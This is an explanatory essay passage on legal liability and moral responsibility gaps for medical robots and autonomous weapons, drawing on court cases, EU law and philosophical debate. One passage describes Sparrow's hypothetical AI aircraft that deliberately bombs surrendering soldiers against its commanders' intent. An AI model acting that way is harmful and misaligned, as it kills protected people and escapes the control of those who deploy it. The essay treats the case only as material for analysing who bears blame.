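The patient lost her case even though the hospital had not warned her about unknown risks. She had suffered nerve damage, a known risk of hip operations that the hospital had told her about, so the missing warning made no difference.

Other ROBODOC patients faced a similar difficulty in proving that the robot was to blame. A review of 44 alleged malpractice cases found the usual complications of hip replacement but none specific to the robot. A separate assessment of the research found higher complication rates with the robot and no proven benefit. Both findings can be true, since a robot can make ordinary injuries more common without causing any new kind of injury. That makes it very hard to show that the robot caused a particular patient's injury.

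The duty to warn patients about a new method continues after the device passes European checks. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022) discusses a later ruling on an artificial spinal disc, in which the Federal Court held that a treatment can count as new even if the device has a CE mark. Hospitals that introduce learning robots in Germany will therefore probably have to tell patients that some risks are unknown.

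### A maker that accepted liability

The company that makes IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, has offered a simpler answer. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in 2018 to give a result without a specialist reading the images. It doesn't act physically, so it isn't a robot in the sense used here, but it raises the same legal problem because the family doctor who uses it usually can't tell whether the result is right.

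The maker of the autonomous diagnostic system agreed to accept liability for its diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance, as a doctor would. The promise covers the system's errors when staff use it as intended, but not a clinic's mistakes, such as photographing the wrong patient or ignoring a positive result. The American Medical Association has since adopted a policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses.

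This makes commercial sense because few doctors would buy a machine whose mistakes they could neither detect nor avoid paying for. It also puts the cost on the company that can improve the software. But a retinal scan produces a result that later examination can show to be right or wrong, while fault in an operation is harder to assign. If a robot cuts a duct that the surgeon has pulled out of position, the two sides' insurers could argue for years about whose error it was. A promise like IDx-DR's would work best for tasks that a robot performs from beginning to end.

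### What changes in the European Union

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies only to products that companies put on the market after the 2026 deadline. A robot already in an operating theatre stays under the old rules, so the first cases under the new ones are probably some years away.

As before, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The biggest changes concern software and proof.

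The directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs inside a robot or on a remote server. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A maker can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the maker controlled the cause, such as a bad update or a missing security update. Under the old rules, a maker could often escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it first sold the product.

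The maker usually has the evidence a patient needs to prove a claim, so the directive allows courts to order disclosure. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

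Another presumption, which could matter even more for learning robots, applies when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. The patient may then need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the maker can try to prove the opposite. The patient would still need some evidence, and courts will have to decide what counts as excessively difficult.

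Approval doesn't protect device makers in Europe as it does in the US under *Riegel*. A defibrillator with a CE mark can still be legally defective. The EU's top court ruled in 2015, under the old directive, that a pacemaker or defibrillator can count as defective if it belongs to a group with an abnormally high risk of failure, even if nobody has shown that that particular device is faulty. The maker may then have to pay for replacing it. According to Simmons & Simmons' *German court decides on liability for suspected faultiness of hip endoprotheses*, a German court has applied the same reasoning to hip implants, but refused the patient compensation for distress she couldn't prove.

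The directive lets makers argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country removes that defence. Makers of neural networks are likely to use it often. The directive does not cover negligence by a surgeon or hospital, which remains a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed another directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

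### When a strike is a war crime

The law treats a civilian hurt by a weapon differently, because much of the killing in war is legal. An attack can lawfully kill civilians if it is aimed at a military target and the expected civilian harm is not excessive, so a prosecutor has to prove more than the harm itself to get someone punished.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a person normally commits a war crime only if they act with intent and knowledge. Someone who sends a drone to kill civilians is as guilty as someone who shoots them, but someone who sends a drone to attack soldiers and doesn't expect it to attack a bus full of civilians is not guilty of a war crime if it does.

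If people chose the petrol station that a Russian drone struck in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and software chose only the point to hit, a prosecutor would focus on whether those people had any reason to think the station was a military target. The software's choice of the propane tanks would hardly help their defence. The practical obstacles are identifying and arresting them, which would be just as hard if a pilot had flown the drone.

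Autonomy makes more difference when people give a weapon a broad instruction and it finds a target that none of them foresaw.

### The gap that Human Rights Watch describes

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that nobody could be held criminally responsible when a robot's own action causes harm. A robot can't form an intention, and courts can't usefully punish it. The operator and the programmer would be guilty only if they had intended the crime, and each could blame the other.

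That leaves the commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they knew or had reason to know of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to applying this to a robot:

1. A robot can't commit a crime, so there is no crime for which the commander could answer.
2. The commander may have had no warning. It is unclear whether a mistake by one robot should put a commander on notice about every robot with the same software.
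3. A commander can't punish a robot, and may be unable to stop one that acts too fast or has lost its radio link.
4. For the same reasons, the commander may lack the "effective control" that the doctrine requires.

Until someone learns of a fault in a weapon, it could repeatedly do things that would be crimes if a soldier did them on purpose. Human Rights Watch gives this as a reason for the ban it wants. It is discussing weapons without effective human oversight, not ones whose operator can review and veto each strike.

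### Heller's reply

Heller, a law professor who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, accepts much of this in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He agrees that a robot can't be guilty, that a commander can't be guilty on its behalf, and that nobody is criminally responsible if a weapon makes a mistake that nobody could foresee.

He objects that the same is true of human soldiers. A soldier who destroys an ambulance, honestly believing it to be a tank, has not committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. The soldier's commander isn't guilty either, because there was no crime to prevent. A bombardier is also not guilty if the wind unexpectedly carries the bombs into a civilian area. Anyone arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons would have to show that they create a bigger gap in accountability than soldiers do.

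Heller also thinks that having many people involved can help prosecutors. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several police officers. The person who switched it on may not have known about the weakness, but the programmer who tested it may have, and could be guilty of aiding a war crime. Prosecutors could use the weapon's records to find out who gave it which instructions. An international tribunal has also held that prosecutors don't have to name the subordinate who committed a crime to get a commander convicted, as long as they show that the subordinate belonged to a group under the commander's control.

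Heller is right about the law, and his comparison is fair. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had a human in the loop, and nobody was convicted. But the comparison leaves out scale. A soldier's misjudgment is usually a single mistake by one person, while a faulty update can put the same mistake into hundreds of drones at once, and they may repeat it many times before a commander is on notice.

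Heller's confidence in digital records also depends on people outside the military being able to see them. A drone usually destroys itself when it attacks, and armies rarely hand over their software.

Armed forces can also discipline their own members without a criminal trial, including for carelessness that falls well short of a war crime. An Army board reportedly recommended such discipline after a Patriot missile shot down an American F/A-18. A military could extend this to autonomous weapons without a treaty, for instance by holding a named officer accountable for each decision to launch one.

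### When the state is responsible

A country is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This avoids most of the difficulty of proving intent. A government can't escape responsibility by blaming its drone's software, since it chose to use the drone.

Land mines offer a precedent, because they also can cause harm after the people who placed them have left. After the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from mines. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* points out that the commission did not treat the absence of a human operator as breaking the chain of responsibility.

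Such claims are hard to enforce. A victim generally can't bring one and has to rely on their own government, which then needs a court or commission with jurisdiction over the other state. That usually requires the other state's consent. Eritrea and Ethiopia set up their commission as part of a peace agreement, but Russia is unlikely to agree to one with Ukraine while it thinks it can win the war.

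### Why families lose in civil courts

Relatives can also try to sue the military or the weapon's maker for damages. Their best chance is probably in the United States, where courts are relatively generous to claimants, but even there claimants nearly always lose.

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992). After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the victims sued the US government for negligence and several companies for defects in the ship's Aegis combat system. They argued that the negligence and the defects had both led the crew to mistake the airliner for a fighter jet.

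People can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it. Congress allows many negligence claims but not those arising from "combatant activities" in time of war. The Ninth Circuit decided that the undeclared fighting in the Persian Gulf counted as war. It gave three reasons for the exception: Congress didn't want troops to worry about lawsuits in battle, it would make little sense to compensate a few of war's many innocent victims, and few Americans would want to punish their own troops for such mistakes.

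The judges also considered the quality of the decision irrelevant. They wrote that the exception applies "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". The ruling is 34 years old, but it fits an autonomous weapon well. As long as someone launched the weapon for a military purpose, the exception would apply however poor the software's decision was.

The companies had no immunity of their own, but the court protected them too, holding that neither the government nor its contractors owed a duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force against. So no jury considered whether the Aegis display was partly to blame.

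The Ninth Circuit at least thought that courts could hear such cases. Three years earlier, in *Nejad v. United States* (1989), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California had held that the same ship's conduct was a matter for the president and the Navy, not the courts.

Human Rights Watch lists further obstacles. The government is also immune from claims over policy choices, which could include the choice of weapon, and from claims that arise in a foreign country. Contractors have a separate defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defence is weaker for weapons that the military buys off the shelf, as it increasingly does with drones, but the protection for combat would remain.

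### Lawsuits that secrecy ended

American troops and their families have had no more success. They generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with military service, so they have sued manufacturers instead, but those suits have failed because of secrecy.

In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx gun, and the estate of one sailor sued the gun's makers and others, claiming that negligent design had left the ship unable to defend itself. The Navy declared the weapons' technical data and the ship's rules for opening fire to be state secrets. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991), the Second Circuit judges ruled that the case could not continue without this information. They also refused to let the estate look for other evidence, which they thought would be no more reliable than "dockside rumor".

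The widow of Nathan White, the F/A-18 pilot killed in 2003, got slightly further. She sued Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, alleging that the system had misidentified friendly aircraft alarmingly often and that the company knew it. Raytheon replied that the Army had known and accepted the Patriot's limits, and that the operators had caused the accident by not following procedures. It said, among other things, that the operators could have ordered the missile to destroy itself in flight, and that an American radar plane had been correctly tracking the jet as friendly.

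Nobody outside the government could check either account. In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), a federal judge in Massachusetts accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but he dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets.

The judges had good reason for concern, since an enemy could use information about when a Patriot misidentifies aircraft. But keeping that information secret also protects the manufacturer from lawsuits by the families of service members the weapon kills. The problem will probably be worse for autonomous weapons, because more of their faults will be in software.

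In the two naval cases, families received money from governments. A concurring judge in *Koohi* noted that the United States had paid the estates of the airliner's passengers without acknowledging any wrongdoing. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims to settle a case Iran had brought before the International Court of Justice. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reports that Iraq apologised for the attack on the Stark and paid $27 million.

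### The two systems side by side

| | Medical robot | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The patient or the family, and sometimes injured staff. In the US, premarket approval blocks many claims against makers. | Relatives can file suits but rarely win. Another state can bring a claim if a court or commission has jurisdiction. |
| Who investigates | The hospital, the maker, the regulator and each side's experts | Usually the military that used the weapon, and sometimes the country it hit or an international prosecutor |
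| What records they can obtain | The patient's medical records and, through a court, the maker's documents and the device's logs | Wreckage and whatever the military releases. It can keep secret data out of court. |
| Who pays | The insurers of the surgeon or hospital, or the maker | A government, usually through a settlement or a voluntary payment |

If an American military medical robot on the battlefield gave a wounded soldier too much fluid and restarted the bleeding, the soldier could not sue the government. A 2019 law lets American troops file claims with the Pentagon for malpractice in military hospitals, but it excludes care in a combat zone. The soldier could try to sue the manufacturer, which might cite the FDA's approval, the military's specifications or the fact that the injury happened in combat. The soldier would probably receive only military disability benefits, which don't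 require proof of fault.

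## Does autonomy leave harm for which no one is morally responsible?

Legal liability does not always match moral responsibility. A court may make a company pay for a harm even though nobody there did anything wrong, and an officer may deserve blame even if no court can try them. For two decades, philosophers have argued about whether learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be expected to answer for it. Answering for a harm can mean explaining it, apologising for it or accepting blame.

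### The argument for a gap

The argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to war. Together, they argue roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew the relevant facts.
2. When a machine has learned its behaviour, everyone who made or used it may lack that control and knowledge.
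3. The machine can't be morally responsible either.
4. So a learning machine can cause harm for which no one is responsible.
5. In a just war, someone must be able to answer for the killing, so it is wrong to use weapons that typically leave no one responsible.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The maker explains in an operating manual what the machine will do, which transfers control, and with it responsibility, to the user. For example, someone whose candle burns their house down in normal use is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

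Machines that learn from experience disrupt this arrangement, because no manual can specify what they will do after learning. A neural network stores what it has learned as connection strengths, which nobody can read like a list of rules. Some machines also learn by trial and error while in use, so they must make mistakes to improve.

Matthias's medical example is software that looks for lung cancer cells where no senior pathologist is available. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias thinks that if they disclosed this, a healthy patient who gets a frightening false diagnosis can't justly hold them responsible. Requiring a pathologist to check each result would defeat the purpose of the software. Matthias doesn't want to give up such machines, but thinks we must address the responsibility gap in both morality and law.

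Sparrow imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be a burden. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the buyer that this could happen, or if the machine's own learning led to choices they could neither predict nor control. Punishing the commander would be unfair because the commander couldn't control those choices either. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people would take as seriously as human suffering. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear the blame.

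Sparrow argues that killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow accepts that every war has accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons that make such deaths the normal result. The autonomous weapons of 2007 did not do this. Sparrow likened them to long-range artillery, whose users accept that some shells will miss.

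### A cut duct and a surrendering column

Suppose a future version of SRT-H, the robot that learned part of gallbladder surgery from recordings, cuts the wrong duct in a patient. Its developers wrote no instruction to make that cut and can't say which recordings led to it. The surgeon agreed to the operation but couldn't inspect the robot's path in advance, because the software generated it during the operation.

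In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) changes Sparrow's example so that the killing is a mistake. A commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone misclassifies surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets and bombs them.

In the surgical case, the weakest step in the argument is the claim that nobody had the relevant knowledge. The developers couldn't have predicted this particular cut, but they would have learned from proper testing roughly how often the robot cuts the wrong duct and which anatomy causes it trouble. They could also stop the robot from learning after it leaves the factory, whereas several of Matthias's examples keep learning in use. Matthias dismisses statistics in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well doesn't guarantee that a particular one will. That is true, but patients don't expect a guarantee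 from a human surgeon either.

The claim that responsibility requires control over the particular act is easier to doubt in the drone case. People blame a drunk driver for hitting someone, even though the driver didn't control who was crossing the road. The claim about missing knowledge is stronger for the drone than for surgery, because an enemy can create conditions that no tester tried.

Few people think that existing machines can bear moral blame. The philosopher Christian List has suggested treating some AI systems like organisations, which can bear a kind of responsibility of their own, but a missile or a surgical robot is a poor candidate. Sparrow's argument has a different difficulty, because it depends on a machine independent enough that its choices are no longer the commander's, yet not independent enough to be a moral agent. The comparison with child soldiers suggests that something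 can be in this position. But most people blame the adults who arm children and send them to fight, including for what the children then do.

The gap may also be smaller than it looks. By Himmelreich's definition, a machine's act leaves a gap only if a person who did the same thing would have been responsible. A surgeon who looks carefully and still misreads unusual anatomy may owe the patient an explanation but doesn't deserve blame, so a robot that makes an equally excusable mistake leaves no gap in blame. Such a gap can arise only when the machine does something that would have been careless or cruel in a person.

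### Responsible for taking the risk

Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control and argues that the commander has it. On this account, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if they gave a certain order and would not happen if they didn't. A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound therefore controls whether the compound is bombed.

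A commander who orders a drone to search a region doesn't control which target it attacks. In a slightly different situation, the same order could have led the drone to attack something else or nothing. But without the order there would have been no danger of an attack. The commander controls the risk and can therefore be responsible for imposing it.

Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who has two captives and starts a machine that randomly kills one of them. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. A commander usually has better intentions than the killer, so Himmelreich adds an example in which the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers on a dangerous mission to save an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The head of the team has to answer for the decision to take that risk, even if it was sensible.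 Whether the head is to blame depends on further facts, such as whether they ignored evidence that the mission was too dangerous.

This reply focuses on the decision to launch, when people had a choice, rather than on the moment of the strike. It is convincing on that point, but Himmelreich deliberately leaves aside whether the commander knew enough to be responsible. In many cases, it would help to add that a commander who sends out a drone without finding out how often it misidentifies targets is responsible for that ignorance. Ignorance excuses the commander only if reasonable testing would not have revealed the problem.

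A further difficulty is what the commander is responsible for. Suppose two commanders launch identical drones under identical conditions, and one drone kills surrendering soldiers while the other finds nothing to attack. If commanders are responsible only for the risk, these two are responsible for the same thing. But Sparrow wanted someone to answer for the deaths themselves. Whether that demand is reasonable depends on whether results beyond people's control can make them more responsible, a disagreement about moral luck that predates autonomous machines.

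Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm is blameless, or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In their view, the real problem is a machine that carries more risk than is morally acceptable. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, likewise argues against Sparrow that our moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for wrongful killing by autonomous weapons.

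Defibrillators show how blame can depend on what people know about a risk. Before the MADIT-RIT trial, doctors who set the devices to react quickly were following the accepted view, and it would be harsh to blame them for the unnecessary shocks that resulted. A doctor who chose the same settings today without a good reason would be easier to blame, even though the device's software and the shock might be the same.

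### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, and describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises part of Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If people can trace the harm to a responsible person, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't an appropriate target of blame, then nobody deserves blame and demanding a culprit is a mistake.

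The dilemma is a good answer to people who want to punish someone after every disaster. It is less satisfying if an organisation has arranged matters so that no one can answer for the harm. When an army replaces a soldier with a drone, someone has chosen to replace a person who could be held responsible, which is not the case when lightning kills a climber. It is fair to ask whoever made that choice to defend it. Tigard could reply that this makes them responsible, so there is still no gap.

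Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that the gaps need not be a problem. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, finds this incoherent. Champagne argues that nobody who properly understands the words can believe in a responsibility gap and remain indifferent to it, just as a calamity that bothers no one would not be a calamity. This objection is about the meaning of words, so Königs could use different words and still ask what people lose when no one is responsible for a particular harm.

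A European Commission report that Danaher cites is more helpful because it separates five possible losses of responsibility. There may be no one to explain the harm publicly, no one to blame for it, or no one to pay for it. In the future, there may also be no one with a duty to keep the machine safe, or no one who tries to become the sort of person who takes responsibility for it.

These losses are not equally serious, and some have remedies that don't require someone to blame. A fund can pay a patient even if nobody wronged them. An investigator with access to the machine's records can explain what happened. Blame is harder to replace, and how much that matters depends on whether punishing wrongdoers is valuable in itself. Losing the duty to keep the machine safe is probably the most dangerous, because without that duty the same fault can cause more deaths.

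Philosophers now use "responsibility gap" for many different things. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes two more precise replacements, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Problems of knowledge and of control do need different remedies. If the Ukrainian account of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is right, people chose the petrol station and installed the software. Someone is then responsible, but the public doesn't know who, and finding out depends on evidence rather than better philosophy.

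### When a gap may be welcome

Danaher goes further than Königs, arguing that some responsibility gaps are good. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which someone has to sacrifice one serious moral claim to meet another, so every option involves some wrong. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may feel guilty whichever they choose.

According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They may persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, leave it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the distress and blame. Leaving the choice to another person only moves that burden. A machine feels no distress, so letting it choose could remove much of the burden, provided people don't then look for a person to blame.

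Danaher accepts delegating tragic choices to a machine only if it is reliable and takes account of the competing moral claims, and only if people still make enough hard choices themselves to remain capable of making them. People should also discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before delegating it, because organisations have an incentive to hide behind complicated software.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who let a machine allocate a hospital's resources are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated the resources themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the later choice is painful, much as two parties can reasonably agree to an arbitrator without being responsible for the ruling. Danaher also doubts that anyone should be blamed for a truly tragic choice.

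Danaher's argument is plausible for battlefield triage, where a medic may have to leave one of two dying soldiers. Letting software rank them may be kinder than leaving the medic with the memory of having chosen. But the shortage of medics may itself be someone's fault, and the use of software shouldn't obscure that. The argument doesn't extend to the cut duct or the surrendering soldiers. Those are mistakes, not tragic choices, and no competing moral claim justified them.

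### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over a machine even when nobody is operating it.

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so its behaviour changes when those reasons change.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

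Neither condition requires anyone to approve the specific action. Both can be applied to a defibrillator and to the Harpy, a loitering munition that seeks out radars.

| | Defibrillator | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant reasons | Stop a deadly rhythm, avoid needless shocks, respect the patient's wishes | Destroy enemy radars, avoid excessive harm to civilians |
| Tracking | Mostly good. It measures signs of a deadly rhythm but can misread them, and it can't detect that a patient no longer wants shocks. | Partial. It responds to the radar's signal but not to civilians nearby. |
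| Tracing | Good if a cardiologist understands the device, chooses the settings and follows the patient | Good if the commander understands its limits, knows the area and accepts responsibility for the launch |

The Harpy is weak on the tracking condition. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that a newer version, the Harpy NG, can search for up to nine hours. Civilians may arrive during that time. A commander can partly make up for this weakness by sending it over open sea or limiting its flight to a few minutes, because the tracking condition applies to the whole system of people and machines.

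A more sophisticated weapon may do better at tracking but worse at tracing. Image-recognition software might detect a school bus that a Harpy would not, but its commander may be much less able to predict when it will fail. Similarly, an insulin pump that sets its own doses may respond better to the patient's needs than fixed settings would. But if no clinician chooses or adjusts the settings, the person who understands the pump and answers for it probably has to be someone at the company.

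Himmelreich presents his account of control as an alternative to this one. He points out that tracking requires more of the machine, which has to respond to moral reasons, while his own definition requires more of the commander, whose order has to make the difference across a range of situations. In practice, tracking is useful before a launch and Himmelreich's definition is useful afterwards. A Harpy responds poorly to moral reasons, which is a reason not to launch it near a town. A commander who launches it there anyway controls the risk and must answer for it.

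### Blaming whoever is nearest

Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to keep three roles in the use of weapons: preventing failures, attracting accountability and exercising moral agency. They would require a high level of human control by default, with exceptions only for particular weapons and uses that states agree on. They call the second role "accountability attractor", which is an unfortunate phrase because a person can attract accountability without having any real control.

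In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage, and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, and the nearest human operator takes the blame, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

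The responsibility gap, in which too little blame is assigned, can lead to the excessive blame that worries Elish. When a harm has no obvious culprit, an organisation under pressure may pick the person who was closest to the controls. The Army board that reportedly wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer who may not have known that the system was ready to fire could be an example. Sparrow saw the same danger in holding commanders responsible, which might satisfy the obligation to the dead but would punish officers for things they could not control.

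Surgery could have the same problem. If a hospital requires a surgeon to watch a robot and stop it in time, it has a person to blame when the robot cuts too deep. Blaming the surgeon is fair only if they had the time, training and information to prevent the cut. A named supervisor should also have the power to refuse to use the machine, because otherwise the job consists mainly of taking the blame.

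### Does the technology widen or narrow accountability?

Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, thinks that whether a weapon is autonomous and whether someone is accountable should not be treated as yes-or-no questions. Many people contribute to a strike, including analysts, planners and those who choose where to send a drone. Software can help with each of their decisions, and an error in one can carry through to the rest.

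Holland Michel uses the term "accountability surface" for the extent to which an organisation holds people accountable in practice for undue harm. The term is adapted from "attack surface", which in computer security means the extent to which a system is open to hacking. Holland Michel argues that the military should ask whether each new tool will expand or shrink its accountability surface.

To answer for harm its machine causes, an institution would have to list the ways the machine and its users could fail and decide beforehand who would be responsible for each failure. It would also need a plan for failures that nobody listed, and should be as open as possible about what it will do when harm occurs. Holland Michel warns that adding a human to the loop doesn't ensure accountability, and that involving more people can make it harder to work out who was responsible.

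People can use the proposal without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is or whether responsibility gaps exist. It also separates accountability from safety. A drone that kills fewer civilians than a pilot would may still leave the relatives of those it kills with fewer answers. That isn't necessarily a reason to choose the pilot, since most people would care more about surviving than about whether someone could be blamed for their death. But an army that gains a safer weapon can usually also keep better records of what it does.

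Hospitals could also ask whether a manufacturer widens or narrows accountability. The maker of the retinal software IDx-DR widened it by accepting liability for the software's mistakes. A company that sells a robot but insists that the supervising surgeon is responsible for everything may narrow it, even though a surgeon is present at every operation.

Holland Michel also cautions against comparing new technology with an ideal past, because militaries often failed to hold people accountable before they had AI. Returning to the old standard would therefore achieve little.

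### What consent changes

A patient with a defibrillator has usually agreed to the risk of a mistaken shock, while people under attack have not agreed to any risk. Consent seems to be the clearest moral difference between the two settings, but it is not directly relevant to whether anyone is morally responsible for the harm.

A patient's consent changes whether the doctor wrongs them by exposing them to a risk, but it doesn't change whether anyone is responsible for doing so. Consent gives nobody more control or foresight. Two patients with the same defibrillator might receive the same unpredictable, mistaken shock, where one agreed to the device and the other's doctor implanted it without asking. Both doctors are responsible for exposing their patients to the risk, but the first patient has no complaint about that, while the second has a serious one.

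Consent also covers only what the patient could reasonably understand. Agreeing to the risk of a mistaken shock doesn't excuse a doctor who chose the settings carelessly or a company that hid a fault. When doctors treat an unconscious patient without consent, the treatment is still meant to benefit the person who bears the risk, which is rarely true of a military attack.

Soldiers are a partial exception. On the usual view, they lose their protection from attack by taking part in the fighting, not by consenting to die, and they regain it when they surrender. That is why Sparrow's example is so disturbing. Civilians have not agreed to the risk or given up their protection, and they usually gain nothing from the strike, so the attacker has to justify endangering them on other grounds, such as the importance of the target and the care taken to spare them.

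The lack of consent therefore strengthens the duty to answer for the risk. A patient can accept beforehand that a device may harm them through nobody's fault, but a civilian has not agreed to the risk of a drone strike. If a drone kills a civilian, the people who launched it owe the relatives an explanation of why they thought the risk was acceptable, even if nobody could have predicted that particular death.
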